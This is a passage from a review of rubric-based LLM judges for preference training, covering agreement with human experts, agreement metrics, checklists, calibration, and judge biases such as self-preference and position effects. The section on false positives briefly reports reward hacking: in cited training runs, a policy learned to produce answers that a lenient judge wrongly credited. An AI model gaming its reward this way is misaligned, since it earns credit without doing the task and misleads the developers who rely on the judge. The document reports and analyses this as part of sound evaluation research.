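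Liu and Wang ran a better-controlled comparison in October 2026. The policy wrote eight answers to each of about 21,600 instructions, most of them from a dataset for training models to follow instructions. Each judge picked the best and worst answers to each instruction, and Liu and Wang used DPO to train a separate copy of the policy on each judge's pairs. ReVeR scored every answer twice and kept a pair only if the two answers' scores differed by more than 5% of the maximum score. Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM found the best and worst answers by comparing answers two at a time. The new test in the table, MulDimIF, uses instructions with several kinds of constraint.

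| Pairs from | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.0 | 33.7 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 53.9 |
| Rubric-RM | 78.9 | 35.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.3 | 34.0 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| ReVeR | 81.7 | 36.7 | 58.7 | 54.5 | 57.9 |

A second version of ReVeR, whose criteria writer was trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 57.4. The first version's largest gain was 7 points on MulDimIF, which fits with its judge's use of programs to check countable constraints. It gained only 1.5 points on Arena-Hard. ReVeR's writer and judge have 4 billion parameters each, so a judge can improve a policy larger than itself. However, ReVeR had first learned from the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

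This experiment shows which rubric judge produced the best pairs, but not how much the rubrics contributed, because it didn't include an ordinary reward model or a judge without a rubric. ReVeR also differs from the other two in its underlying model, training data and use of programs. Liu and Wang trained each policy only once, so the half-point difference between the two versions of ReVeR is weak evidence that one is better. The 2.4-point gap between ReVeR and Rubric-ARM is stronger evidence.

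### Does it matter which rubric or filter developers use?

RLCF's weakness on AlpacaEval may come partly from how it weights the criteria. *Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the sampled answers. In the email example, all three emails decline the meeting, so declining would presumably count for little and naming another day for a lot. Training Qwen3-8B with rewards weighted this way improved its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 11.8%, a better result than holistic reward models and earlier checklist methods achieved.

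For rDPO, the image-question method, filtering determined whether training helped. Training on the full method's pairs raised the model's average on the developers' own test from 59.48 to 61.01. Dropping either the limit on reusing answers or the conditions on essential criteria left the trained model below its starting score. The starting model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers, and prompting it to be concise had cut its score to about 52.4. Yu and colleagues trained it on concise answers, so rDPO also made the model briefer without that loss.

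In a separate experiment on questions about diagrams, charts and reasoning with images, training on pairs filtered by rubric improved the model on all three tests, raising its average score to 82.69. Filtering by outcome instead made the model worse than it was before training. Chen and colleagues conclude that the filtering method matters more than the amount of data.

The exact choice of rubric sometimes matters much less. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) describes a method that selects training examples on which several judges agree. When the rubric or the family of judges changed, the selected examples had a 71% to 85% overlap with the original set. Yet the trained models' IFEval scores stayed between 56.6 and 57.0, and their scores on two conversation tests barely changed. The full set has only 1,871 labelled answers, so it may be too small to reveal differences between rubrics.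 Or reasonable rubrics may agree on the clearest examples, and those examples may account for most of the effect of training.

*RubricOpt* (2026) tests a different use of rubrics. It compares two methods that train on the same preference pairs, one of which also gives the policy an eight-factor rubric as text. This separates the effect of showing the model the rubric from the effect of using it to choose the pairs. With a 4-billion-parameter model and pairs from HelpSteer3, the full rubric improved the score by 0.0023 over ordinary DPO, a null result. A shorter rubric with only the common factors improved it by 0.0090. On pairs from Tülu 3, the full rubric's gains were larger, at 0.0420 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.0961 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Refining the rubric before a second round of training on HelpSteer3 gave no improvement over keeping the original.

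## How well do model judges match people who use the same rubric?

On many rubrics, the best model judges agree with experts about as often as the experts agree with each other. This is limited evidence that the judges are reliable, because experts disagree a lot on some rubrics, and a judge can match their rate of agreement while contradicting verdicts they share.

### How often do two experts agree?

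Developers can prepare for human grading by choosing qualified raters and tightening the criteria. Scale AI did both for the test of legal and financial advice described in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 182 professionals who passed a résumé check and a qualification test. Lawyers needed a law degree, and finance experts needed a master's degree, a CFA qualification or at least six years of experience. Each criterion had to cover one point, be judged true or false, and contain everything a rater needed to score it. A second expert reviewed and edited the work.

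Later, independent experts agreed that 93.9% of the criteria were valid. Two people can accept a criterion and still disagree about whether an answer meets it, so Akyürek and colleagues had two experts grade answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. The experts' agreement was 0.589 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only moderate, even though most readers were supposed to score the criteria alike.

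Investment bankers agreed with each other much more often in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Two of them independently checked 2,464 criteria against spreadsheets, slides and other files that AI agents had produced for 24 tasks. They gave the same verdict 92.1% of the time, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. Many of these criteria leave little room for opinion. About a fifth require the rater to recompute a figure, and others require the rater to check whether a number matches its source or whether a required section is there.

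*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians and found that raters disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Each case is one criterion applied to one answer, and 94% of cases have exactly two raters.

### Why do experts disagree?

HealthBench's developers suggested several reasons why doctors disagree, including ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations and different attitudes to risk. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure such causes. They found that differences between strict and lenient doctors explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between criteria explain 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case or on chance.

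Missing information has the clearest effect on disagreement between raters. Another group of physicians had already labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Raters split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. They split on only 13.4% when the medical question itself had no settled answer, perhaps because doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer should admit the doubt. However, the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer conversations would not remove most of it.

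The wording of the criteria has a smaller effect. Raters disagreed slightly more on criteria that call for a value judgement than on criteria about facts. They also disagreed more on borderline answers than on clearly good or bad ones, but this is partly true by definition, because raters can't disagree much about an answer that nearly all of them pass.

Raters may also disagree with themselves. No HealthBench doctor graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement arises because the same doctor would grade a case differently at another time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists re-examining biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

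The criteria can change during a project. Rao and Callison-Burch note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that HealthBench's developers refined their criteria to suit the grading model. If raters have already scored some answers before a revision, the old and new verdicts are hard to compare unless the raters regrade those answers. Revising criteria for a particular judge may also raise its agreement with people on that test without making it a better judge elsewhere.

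### What do the agreement measures mean?

Percent agreement is the share of verdicts on which two raters, or a rater and a judge, agree. It can look high when most verdicts are "met". The invented example below compares a judge with a rater on two sets of 100 verdicts.

| | Mostly met | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "met" | 89 | 45 |
| Only the rater says "met" | 1 | 5 |
| Only the judge says "met" | 9 | 5 |
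| Both say "not met" | 1 | 45 |
| **Percent agreement** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.14** | **0.80** |
| **Macro-F1** | **0.56** | **0.90** |

In the first set, the judge misses nine of the ten failures the rater found. A judge that marked everything as met without reading the answers would also agree with the rater 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

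$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that would result if the rater and the judge gave verdicts at random while keeping their overall rates of "met". In the first set the rater says "met" 90% of the time and the judge 98%, so $p_e$ is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.884, only slightly below the observed agreement of 0.90.

Macro-F1 treats the two verdicts as equally important, however rare one of them is. For each verdict, let $a$ be the number of times both give it, and $b$ and $c$ the number of times only one of them does. Then

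$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c},$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the two results. In the first set, $F_1$ is 0.95 for "met" but only 0.17 for "not met". Papers report macro-F1 either as a fraction or, multiplied by 100, as points.

Correcting for chance agreement widens the gap between the bankers and the doctors. The bankers' 92.1% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.82. The HealthBench doctors marked 77% of criteria as met, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and their actual agreement of 77.5% gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. Dücker and colleagues score judges mainly by $F_1$ on unmet criteria. In their data, 66.3% of criteria were met, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would be 66.3% accurate but have an $F_1$ of zero.

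For scores with several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Rank correlation ignores the levels and measures only how similarly two sets of scores order the answers, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order. In their tests of Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3 Flash scored chatbot conversations an average of 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, but its rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.81.

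Preference training needs the judge to rank answers correctly, and a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount still picks the same winners. But a correlation across 100 different conversations can be high simply because the judge recognises very good and very bad ones, so it doesn't show how well the judge would rank two similar answers to one instruction.

### How accurate are the judges?

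In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI compared five judges with the majority vote of a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The judges and the panel applied the same rubrics to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. A false positive is a criterion that the judge passed and the panel failed, and a false negative is the reverse. Both rates are shares of all verdicts.

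| Judge (all figures in %) | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False positives, medical | False positives, science | False negatives, medical | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
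| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The weaker judges are mostly too generous. Qwen3-30B-A3B passed a great many criteria that the panel failed and almost never did the reverse. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because GPT-OSS-20B has fewer parameters than the Qwen model and agreed with the panel far more often.

The panel is made of models, so Mahmoud and colleagues also checked it against people. Medical and science experts had graded answers from older GPT-4 models to 100 questions in each field, with about 3,200 verdicts per field. Against these verdicts, the three panel members scored a macro-F1 of 79.4 to 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

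By this test, GPT-OSS-120B matches experts as well as the panel members do. It disagrees with the panel on about 8% of verdicts, and we have no strong reason to assume the panel is right in those cases. GPT-4o-mini is worse by either standard, but it is only 3 to 7 points further from the experts than the panel members are, while it trails GPT-OSS-120B by 9 to 16 points in agreement with the panel. The measures and answers differ, so these gaps aren't strictly comparable. Still, a judge that agrees with a panel of models probably does so partly because it resembles other models. Panel members agreed with the rest of the panel 95% to 97% of the time.

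Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern using one measure throughout. They compared four judges (three inexpensive language models and a decision model) on seven sets of graded human ratings. The table gives weighted kappas, and its last column compares each rater with the average of the others.

| Material | Judges with one another | Judges with people | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
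| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single chatbot turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | – |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies about a topic | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in a persona | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On every dataset, the judges agreed with one another more than with people. But they matched the average human rating at least as well as a single rater did on four of the six datasets with several raters, and nearly as well on a fifth. The exception was the essays, which they scored lower than the human raters did. The raters had the original instructions for each dataset, while the judges had rubrics written by Rao and Callison-Burch, so some of the gap may come from grading conventions missing from the rubrics. On HelpSteer2, a constant guess matched the human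 score exactly 60.0% of the time, compared with 39% to 55% for the three language models.

A judge also needs to see what the raters saw. Dücker and colleagues' own judge, Gandalf, opens the agents' files and runs checks on them. With Gemini 3 Flash, it reached an $F_1$ of 0.864 on unmet criteria. Another judge, which could read the record of the agent's actions but could not open the files, fell well short of the best judges on the banking tasks.

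### Is matching an expert good enough?

In law and finance, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with Akyürek and colleagues' experts at kappas of 0.605 and 0.603, slightly above the 0.589 between the two experts. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.535. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against doctors, while doctors scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the doctors' disagreement, rather than a weakness of the model, probably limits the judge's score.

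That limit is real, but it is higher than the rate at which doctors agree. Suppose that every case has two raters and that they split on 22.5% of cases. Any verdict on a split case matches one doctor and contradicts the other. A judge that was right whenever the doctors agreed would therefore match an individual doctor's verdict

$$0.775 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.225 \approx 0.89$$

of the time. The doctors match each other only 77.5% of the time. If a judge matched individual doctors at that same rate, it would have to contradict both doctors on 14.5% of the cases where they agreed. Those are the cases where the judge is most likely to be plainly wrong, and an overall comparison with human agreement hides them. Reporting accuracy separately for unanimous and split cases would reveal them.

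### Why false positives do more damage in training

The kind of error a judge makes matters as well as how often it errs. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 sampled answers meet a hard criterion. A judge whose only error is to fail 10% of the good answers passes 45 answers, all of which meet the criterion. A judge whose only error is to pass 10% of the bad answers passes 95 bad answers along with the 50 good ones, so only 34% of the answers it passes meet the criterion.

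In a single pair of answers, the two errors have similar effects, since either can turn a clear win into a tie. Undeserved credit has more effect than the other error when developers choose the highest-scoring of many answers, because they tend to select answers that received it. The difference is larger still in online reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to produce such answers more often, as it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

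False negatives also do harm. If nearly all answers meet a criterion, most of the answers that a judge fails may be good ones, and some will become the rejected half of a preference pair. Both kinds of error are therefore a concern for a developer who rejects the lowest-scoring answer. But the criteria that matter most in training tend to be the ones the policy still fails, and on those criteria, passing bad answers does more harm than failing good ones.

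### Does a checklist bring judges closer to people?

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) offers the strongest evidence that it does. People first divided broad qualities such as fluency into narrower ones and wrote a yes/no question for each. GPT-4o then added questions and removed those that were redundant or irrelevant. The score is again the share of "yes" answers. Lee and colleagues tested 12 judge models on news summaries and conversational replies, and compared the checklists with G-Eval, in which the judge gives each quality a single score. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings of the summaries.

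| Judge | Single scores | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Mistral Small | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Average of all 12 judges | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The checklist's scores correlated better with human ratings than single scores did for all 12 judges on summaries and for 10 of 12 on conversations. The checklist helped most where single scores matched people poorly, and did little for the best judges. It also raised the average agreement between judges by 0.45, which is useful to a developer who may have to switch judges, although models can agree on a wrong verdict.

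Some of the gain may come from the finer scale. The single-score judge gives each quality one whole number, which produces many ties, while 20 yes/no questions allow 21 different scores. Ties make it harder to match a human ranking even if the judge assesses the text equally well.

Cook and colleagues reported that TICK's model-written checklists bring judges' assessments closer to people's. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested this more widely in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways, one of which used TICK's prompt, and gave them to eight judges. The judges chose the better answer in 885 pairs from LLMBar, a test on which human raters agree more than 90% of the time, and scored 250 answers to InFoBench instructions from 1 to 5.

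They also tried using checklists selectively. Each judge first assessed an answer or pair ten times without a checklist, and received a checklist only if the ten verdicts were inconsistent. When judges chose between two answers, this made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, and often worked better than both always using a checklist and never using one. When they scored single answers, it made no significant difference in any of the 48. No method of writing checklists was best for every judge and task. TICK's prompt was the best option for three of the eight judges in the pairwise task, and the worst for one judge in the scoring task.

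Six of the eight judges did worst at comparing pairs of answers when they had no checklist. This supports using checklists for preference data, where the aim is to find the better of two answers. However, these judges saw both answers together, whereas RLCF scores each answer separately, which is closer to the task where Furuhashi and colleagues found no benefit from checklists.

Lee and colleagues saw some of their largest gains with weak judges, while Furuhashi and colleagues found that checklists only slightly improved small models' judgments of paired responses. Different baselines probably explain much of this gap. Lee and colleagues' baseline was G-Eval, whose judge wrote only a score. Furuhashi and colleagues' baseline judge explained its reasoning before each verdict and combined ten attempts, and a checklist adds less when the judge already works through the requirements.

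Overall human scores are a noisy target for judging a checklist, so they may also hide a benefit of using one. Experts who gave InFoBench answers a single score from 1 to 5 agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.353 on the easy instructions and 0.519 on the hard ones. Qin and colleagues found that experts agree more when they answer yes/no questions.

Furuhashi and colleagues looked for the questions responsible when a checklist moved a judge away from the human scores. For about 40% of the questions in those checklists, removing that question alone brought the judge closer to the human scores, though usually by very little. When they read a sample of these apparently harmful questions, they considered over 85% usable, and 77% of those overlapped with questions that people had written. They take this as a sign that the human scores are inconsistent, but it is also possible that a small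 judge misapplied a sensible question, or that the experts noticed a failure and decided it hardly mattered.

The studies suggest that checklists help most when the judge would otherwise give only a score, or when a choice between two answers is difficult for it. There is little evidence that they improve the scoring of single answers by a judge that already reasons and votes. Furuhashi and colleagues suspected that checklists suit closed questions, which have one expected answer, better than open ones. They classified the questions in their tests but did not check this by comparing the gains for each type.

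### Which person should the judge match?

A judge can differ from a rater consistently, and developers can correct for that. In 2024, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues proposed such a method in *LLM-Rubric*. A language model answers nine questions about a conversation, on matters such as conciseness and the quality of citations, and gives a probability to each possible answer. A small neural network then predicts how a particular rater $a$ would score the conversation:

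$$\hat{y}_a = f(p_1, \dots, p_9;\ \theta, \theta_a),$$

where $p_1$ to $p_9$ are the sets of probabilities, $\theta$ contains what the raters have in common, and $\theta_a$ contains what is particular to this one. This is calibration. If one rater is strict and another cares mainly about citations, the network can learn both habits from their past scores. Its predictions of overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4, had a typical error below 0.5, about half the error without calibration.

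A simpler approach is to show the judge graded examples. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests of Autorubric, five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with teaching assistants from 78.0% to 80.7% on students' chemistry answers. The examples corrected 54 of 819 verdicts but introduced 32 new errors. Dücker and colleagues instead give the judge written guidance on a field's conventions, such as which accounting entries should be negative.

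Calibration doesn't always change the training data. Shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change which answer wins each pair, though it can change which answers pass a minimum-score filter. Learning which criteria a rater cares about can change the winner.

In the example of the emails that decline a meeting, email A keeps to the word limit and beats the longer email B by 9.1 points because the limit has a weight of 80. Someone who gave the limit a weight of 15 and left the other weights alone would prefer B, even though both people had read the emails and the rubric correctly. A judge calibrated to the person who used 80 would label A as chosen, and one calibrated to the person who used 15 would label it as rejected.

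When there is no single human standard, a majority vote hides the disagreement, and two raters who disagree have no majority. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full set of human verdicts, so that developers can tell a judge that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of doctors. DPO still needs one label per pair, so developers could drop the pairs whose order depends on whose standard they use. They would keep A over C, because the word limit would need a weight of about 800 before C ranked higher. But they would drop A over B, and the trained model would then learn nothing from that pair about how strictly to keep to a word limit.

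## What systematic errors do rubric judges make?

Averaging several scores reduces a judge's random errors but not its biases, which push scores the same way every time. A judge can therefore be very consistent and still be biased. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), judges repeated their verdicts at least 98% of the time when only the random seed changed, but they reversed many verdicts when the researchers changed the other criteria in the prompt.

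For preference pairs, a judge's biases matter most when they affect the two answers differently, because shifting both scores equally doesn't change which answer wins.

### Self-preference

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer the same prompts and then judge all the answers, one criterion at a time. Let $F(J,G)$ be the share of the criteria failed by model $G$'s answers that judge $J$ wrongly passes. The measure of self-preference is

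$$\text{ratio}(J) = \frac{F(J,J)}{\text{average of } F(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}.$$

Models from the judge's own family don't count as unrelated. A ratio of 1 means the judge is as lenient with its own answers as with other models' answers, and a higher ratio indicates self-preference.

This measure requires knowing which criteria an answer really fails. On IFEval, code can check this. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, each criterion is a unit test that checks a program's output for one input, and the judge has to predict whether the program passes. HealthBench has no such ground truth, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large judges from different families. The table shows the ratios for six of the 12 judges, with 95% intervals.

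| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
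| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios are above 1, but only two are clearly above it (Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B). GPT-5's ratio is 1.47, but its interval is so wide that this is weak evidence. On LiveCodeBench, eight ratios are clearly above 1, and the other four have intervals that include 1. On HealthBench, six are clearly above 1, two have intervals that include 1, and four are clearly below 1, meaning those judges were stricter with their own answers. Self-preference is therefore common but not universal, and a judge can show it on one test and not on another.

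GPT-5 can have both a ratio of 20 and an accuracy of 97% on the same test because accuracy covers every verdict, while the ratio covers only failed tests and compares two rates that can both be small. Since no rate can exceed 100%, a ratio of 20 means that GPT-5 wrongly passed at most 5% of unrelated models' failed tests, on average. Suppose GPT-5 wrongly passes 200 of the 500 tests that its own programs fail (40%), and 40 of the 2,000 tests that each unrelated model's programs fail (2%). The ratio is 20, but the 200 errors are only 0.3% of the 68,220 verdicts (12 models times 5,685 tests).

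GPT-5's mistakes might also be harder to spot because it is a better programmer. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping answers by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 and 14.7 in the two hardest groups and 7.4 in the next, so difficulty explains only part of the effect. For GPT-oss-120B, the ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, and both intervals include 1. Some of the remaining effect may not be favouritism, because if GPT-5 misunderstands a problem when it writes a program, it may well misunderstand it the same way when it judges the program.

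On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the five-judge reference did, after subtracting its average leniency towards all models. Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. These gaps are large enough to change a ranking of models, although GPT-5 may sometimes have been right when the five judges were wrong.

Rubric judging seems to reduce self-preference. On IFEval, the bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers side by side than when they checked each answer against the criteria. But judges that read one answer and reported only how many criteria it met showed about as little bias. All these judges had the same criteria, so the advantage may come from seeing one answer at a time.

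Self-preference matters less for RLCF than these numbers suggest. Its judge and policy are both Qwen2.5 models, but both answers in a pair come from the policy, so a judge that favors Qwen models should raise both scores. The risk is greater when the answers come from several models. The Apertus developers used a Qwen judge, and 76% of their chosen answers came from Qwen models, which could reflect better answers, the judge's preference for its own family, or both. Using a judge from a different family than any of the models that wrote the answers would avoid the problem without extra model calls.

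Pombal and colleagues also tested a majority vote of five judges from different model families. On IFEval, the vote was at least as accurate as its members and reduced self-preference without eliminating it, but it required five times as many calls. The benefit came mainly from including accurate judges and less from the variety of families.

Removing criteria on which judges disagree also reduced the bias. However, finding them takes extra work, because a developer must first collect verdicts from several judges, and the disputed criteria may be important. In the email example, politeness would probably be removed before the word limit, and an email would then lose no points for being rude.

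### The order of levels and criteria

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. A pointwise judge sees only one answer, but its prompt still contains lists. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, kept the answers the same but changed the order of the score levels within a criterion, such as the descriptions of scores 1 to 5, and the order of the criteria when one prompt covered several.

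The score levels were presented in ten orders: the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 (such as 2-3-4-5-1) and the five rotations of 5-4-3-2-1. Each score appears twice in each position, so a judge that ignores position would pick each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Because the bias differs between judges, no single order is safe for all of them.

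A criterion's position in the list significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The score gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a 5-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and reached 0.80 for Qwen3.5-9B on summaries.

These shifts can change which answer scores highest. With four answers per prompt, averaging scores over the ten orders of score levels, instead of using only the standard order, changed the top answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since four answers scored from 1 to 5 often tie and averaging can separate them.

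Averaging over the ten orders is called balanced permutation, and it removes position bias by design. Xu and colleagues compared it with ten judgements in the standard order. Its scores correlated significantly better with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for strongly biased judges, and never significantly worse. Ten random orders worked about as well.

The remedy multiplies the number of calls, but a few orders give most of the improvement. Three orders recovered 70% of the improvement in correlation and five recovered 87%, while repeating the standard order ten times recovered only 8%. RLCF already collects 25 scores per criterion, so its developers could spread these over several orders without collecting more. Scoring would probably still be a little slower, because the software could reuse less of the prompt.

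Changing the prompt takes fewer resources but is less effective. Telling the judge to ignore the order made almost no difference, while adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

### Interference between criteria

Order effects are one sign of a broader problem called interference, in which the verdict on one criterion depends on the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* measures it by having a judge assess each criterion alone and then up to ten together. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of criteria, but kept every verdict the same in only 36% of conversations. The second number follows from the first, because nine verdicts that each have an 88.7% chance of staying the same will all do so about 34% of the time. The 36% is imprecise, however,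 because it appears to represent 18 conversations in a test set of only 50.

In three other tests, the researchers changed the number of criteria, shuffled their order, or added criteria from unrelated conversations. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points when it assessed two criteria together and 0.36 when it assessed eight. When the researchers added unrelated criteria, all its scores stayed the same in only 20% of cases.

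In one example, an assistant filled in a blank about business ethics with a plausible but imprecise term and cited no source. Qwen3-14B gave the answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it scored the two criteria separately. When it scored them together, it gave 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality. This shift would change the total only if the criteria had unequal weights.

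Judging each criterion in a separate call prevents interference between criteria, including the effects of their order, but not the effects of the order of score levels. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, separate calls cost up to about 1.8 times as much as one call for the whole rubric. Pombal and colleagues also found slightly more self-preference with separate calls.

The interference study proposes training the judge instead, with a method called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA). The judge writes an assessment covering the whole list of criteria. A slowly updated copy of the judge then calculates the probability of each word in each part of that assessment, given only the relevant criterion. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's, so that it learns to assess each criterion as if the others weren't there. A second term in the loss preserves the format and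 the way verdicts are written. The method needs no human labels or stronger model. The table shows the percentage of cases in which joint and separate scoring agreed on every criterion.

| Judge | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after | ResearchQA, before | ResearchQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | 34 | 22 | 59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 | 38 | 23 | 52 |
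| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 36 | 25 | 42 |

SARA helped a lot on ResearchQA but did not help the largest judge on HealthBench. The trained judges also write more, about 50% more for Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, which reduces the savings from joint scoring.

More consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of HealthBench criteria when it scored them together and 72.9% when it scored them separately. After training, its agreement when scoring them together fell to 73.1%. Separate scoring may not have been the better standard for this judge, perhaps because related criteria sometimes help it notice something it would otherwise miss. The two larger Qwen models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they scored criteria separately. Using human labels, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics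 in Agentic Scenarios?* that checking criteria in batches saves effort but reduces accuracy.

A related bias is the halo effect, in which a general impression of an answer affects the score on every quality. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes judges that give similar scores across qualities even when some are objectively weaker. People do this too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges with two human raters who scored the same qualities on the same essay sets, and no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human. An initial comparison had found a stronger halo effect in the judges than in one group of human raters, but that group had scored different essay sets.

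### Do judges overrate long or weak answers?

Length bias is hard to establish because longer answers may also have better content. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six configurations of two models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade one another's answers. Most of the rubrics included the official answer. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and scored almost the same, averaging 0.875 against 0.868. Lin concludes that longer answers to a question score higher because they meet more of the rubric's criteria.

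That explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only two families of writers. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and the judges rewarded length, the two effects could cancel out. Research on essay scoring gives the explanation mixed support. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that a Llama judge's scores were less closely tied to length than human scores on one set of essays and moderately more closely tied on another. Most of the bias it found came from judges being too strict or too lenient overall. Filters that limit the difference in length within a pair may therefore solve a smaller problem for rubric judges than for holistic ones.

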